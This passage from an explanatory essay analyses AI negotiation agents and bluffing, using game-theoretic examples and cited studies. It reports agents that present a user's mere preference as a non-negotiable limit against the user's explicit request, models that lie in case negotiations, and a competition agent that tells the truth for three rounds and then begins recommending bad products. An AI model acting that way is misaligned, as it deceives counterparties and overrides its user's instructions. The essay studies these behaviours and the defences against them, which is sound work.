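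Much more often, agents invented a limit by presenting something their user merely preferred as fixed. One user called a figure "a strong target, not a hard minimum" and asked the agent not to invent a stricter limit, but the agent told the other side that the figure was non-negotiable. Agents misrepresented preferences this way in 2.9% of negotiations without a user present and 17.4% with one. The behavior was almost uncorrelated with the agent's payoff (median correlation 0.08), so agents misreported their users' limits for little or no gain.

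Broader measures of lying give higher rates. In *PieArena*, Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2026) tested models on cases from business school negotiation courses and had a judge assess the transcripts for deception. The lie rate was about 40% for Gemini 3 Pro, 34% for GPT-5.2 and 32% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, while xAI's models had rates in single digits or the low teens. These rates cover lies about anything in the case, so they don't measure how often a model falsely says "I can't go lower".

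The 17.4% figure doesn't strictly qualify either, because it covers all negotiations and doesn't measure how often agents with real limits insist. But it can serve as a rough guide. If 17.4% of low-cost camera sellers bluffed and every high-cost seller made the claim, the claim would raise the probability of a high cost to 0.71, and the buyer should pay. At that rate, insistence from an AI agent would still be worth believing. But if agents generally believed it, the next generation of trained sellers would have a reason to bluff more.

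### Proof and promises

A buyer could pay 85 only to sellers who prove their cost. If two thirds of high-cost sellers can do so and forgeries fail, the buyer earns 28 + 0.3 × ⅔ × 15 = 31. Believing everyone earns 32.5, but only until low-cost sellers adapt. The 31 lasts because claims without proof don't get them a higher price. The remaining third of high-cost sellers, such as someone whose rival offer came by phone, lose the sale because they can't document their cost.

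Proof can also hurt the sellers who have it. A seller who shows the buyer a dealer's offer of 80 reveals that 81 is enough, and could lose four fifths of the gain from selling at 85. Models use such information. Erdogan and colleagues had pairs of agents exchange goods, and told them either how the other side ranked the goods or exactly how much it valued them. With exact values, GPT-6 Sol's total gains fell from 98% to 91% of the maximum. It and some other models also made more counteroffers that increased their own gain but shrank the total. In price bargaining, Grok 4.7's score for reaching even agreements fell from 0.71 to 0.17 when it knew the exact limits rather than only that a deal was possible. But Claude Sonnet 5's gains from trade rose from 72% to 86% with exact values.

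An honest seller could reveal less by showing the letter to a third party who confirms only that the offer is above 60. In a market with many possible costs, that confirmation would justify refusing 60 without revealing that the seller would accept slightly more than 80. Liu remarks that current models often fail to exploit a limit they know, so full disclosure may hurt the seller less now than it will against trained negotiators.

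Another defence is to ask for something in return, but this can drive away honest sellers. Suppose the buyer will pay 85 if the seller adds delivery, which is worth 10 to the buyer. If delivery costs the seller 4, both kinds of seller agree. The buyer then earns 25 even when everyone bluffs, which is better than 15 but still below 28. If delivery costs 6, a high-cost seller refuses, because they gain only 5 from the sale, and only bluffers agree.

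A useful condition has to cost a bluffer more than it costs an honest seller. For example, the seller could promise to refund twice the difference if they sell the same model for less within a month. A low-cost seller who regularly sells at 60 would owe 50 if discovered. Bluffing gains 25, so the promise deters it when the chance of discovery is above one half. A high-cost seller who never goes below 80 would owe at most 10. The promise hurts honest sellers whose costs fall unexpectedly, for instance because a new model comes out and the old stock has to be cleared.

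### Discounting repetition

Since a bluffer loses nothing by repeating a claim, an agent might ignore repeated claims. *Game-Theoretic Solvers with Bayesian Opponent Modeling and Moral Rhetoric Framing for GLEE* (Arnold, 2026) describes an agent with such a rule. Arnold built it for a competition in which programs bargain, haggle and make sales pitches against people and other AI agents, and it finished 55th of 198.

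In the sales game, a seller knows whether each round's product is good and the buyer doesn't. If the seller sends the same message for three rounds, Arnold's agent treats it as uninformative. This is sensible against a seller who recommends everything, but unfair to an honest seller who has three good products in a row and describes them in the same words. If half of all products are good, any three consecutive products will all be good one time in eight.

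The agent treats repeated offers very differently. When bargaining over a sum that shrinks with delay, it estimates the opponent's patience, δ, the fraction of a payoff's value that survives one round of waiting. A textbook result gives the side making an offer a share of

(1 − δ of the opponent) ÷ (1 − δ of the agent × δ of the opponent).

In an early version, one unusual demand moved the estimate of the opponent's δ from 0.82 to 0.92. For an agent with a δ of 0.9, the formula would cut its share from 69% to 47%. Arnold fixed this by giving a first observation only a quarter of its normal weight. But if the opponent's demand has not changed for three offers, the agent counts the latest one twice, so that its estimate adjusts faster to an opponent who is plainly holding out.

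Holding out is some evidence of patience, as long as impatient opponents do it less. An impatient opponent who knows the agent's rule can break that assumption by holding out for three rounds. Arnold's agent has a partial safeguard, lowering its demand more slowly once it has confirmed a holdout, but confirmation normally takes 14 offers. The agent concedes even more readily when haggling over a price, where it accepts any profitable offer that has not changed for three rounds. Arnold's reason is that waiting costs nothing in this game, so a stalled negotiation can end only when someone walks out. A camera buyer with this rule would pay 85 to any seller who asked for it three times, even if the seller said nothing else.

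In simulations against 11 kinds of artificial opponent, replacing the agent's estimates with fixed assumptions barely changed its average bargaining score (0.234 instead of 0.238). So the double counting had little effect against opponents who weren't trying to exploit it.

### Limits the agent can't change

An owner can take some decisions away from the agent. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) gives its agents hard limits, forbids deals that lose money and makes them calculate their payoff before acting. *Anchor-and-Resume Concession Under Dynamic Pricing for LLM-Augmented Freight Negotiation* (2026) goes further by having a conventional program set every price, so the language model, if used at all, only writes the messages.

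The second design stops tone from directly affecting price, but it still rewards waiting. If the program raises the buyer's offer evenly from 50 to 85 over ten rounds, a low-cost seller who works out the schedule will turn down the offer of 60 and collect 85 at the end.

The level of the limit also matters. A camera buyer whose owner sets a limit of 100 will never lose money, but can still pay 85 to every bluffer. A limit of 60 makes the agent the committed buyer from the start of this section, who earns 28 and never buys from a high-cost seller. This lower limit can also stop bluffing if sellers believe in it and risk losing the sale. But nobody can check the claim "My owner won't let me go above 60", and the agents in Pan and colleagues' experiment made up similar claims. An owner who really has set a limit may need to prove it, for instance by letting the marketplace display it.

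### Reputation across deals

When a seller expects to return, buyers can deter bluffing by refusing to deal again with anyone they catch. Suppose they discover half of all bluffs, and a seller they stop dealing with loses 20 on each later sale. If the seller has at least three later sales to lose, the expected loss exceeds the 25 gained by bluffing. This threat doesn't deter someone with only one camera to sell. Buyers can't distinguish a one-time bluffer from an honest person selling a single item, so a rule that trusts only established sellers shuts out newcomers and occasional sellers, including honest ones.

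Arnold's agent at first gave distrusted sellers another chance, because they might have been unlucky. In 102 completed games, only 4.2% of these second-chance purchases were good products, compared with 76.3% of purchases from trusted sellers. Arnold then removed the second chances, so honest sellers whom the agent has misjudged can no longer correct its opinion.

In the simulations, the agent scored 0.312 in the sales game without its model of trust and 0.269 with it. Arnold attributes the lower score to simulated opponents who were less deceptive than the live ones. But the agent scored higher without the model against all 11 kinds of opponent, including one that always recommended buying when it was the seller. Caution seems to have lowered the agent's score even against opponents that gave it good reason to be cautious.

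An honest record can also be part of a bluffing strategy. When Arnold's agent was the seller, it told the truth for the first three rounds, then began to recommend bad products at 70% of the rate that would have made a rational buyer indifferent. He added the honest rounds because a buyer who discovered one bluff could stop buying for the rest of the game. A buyer who started trusting sellers after three honest rounds would have begun to trust this one just as it started to lie.
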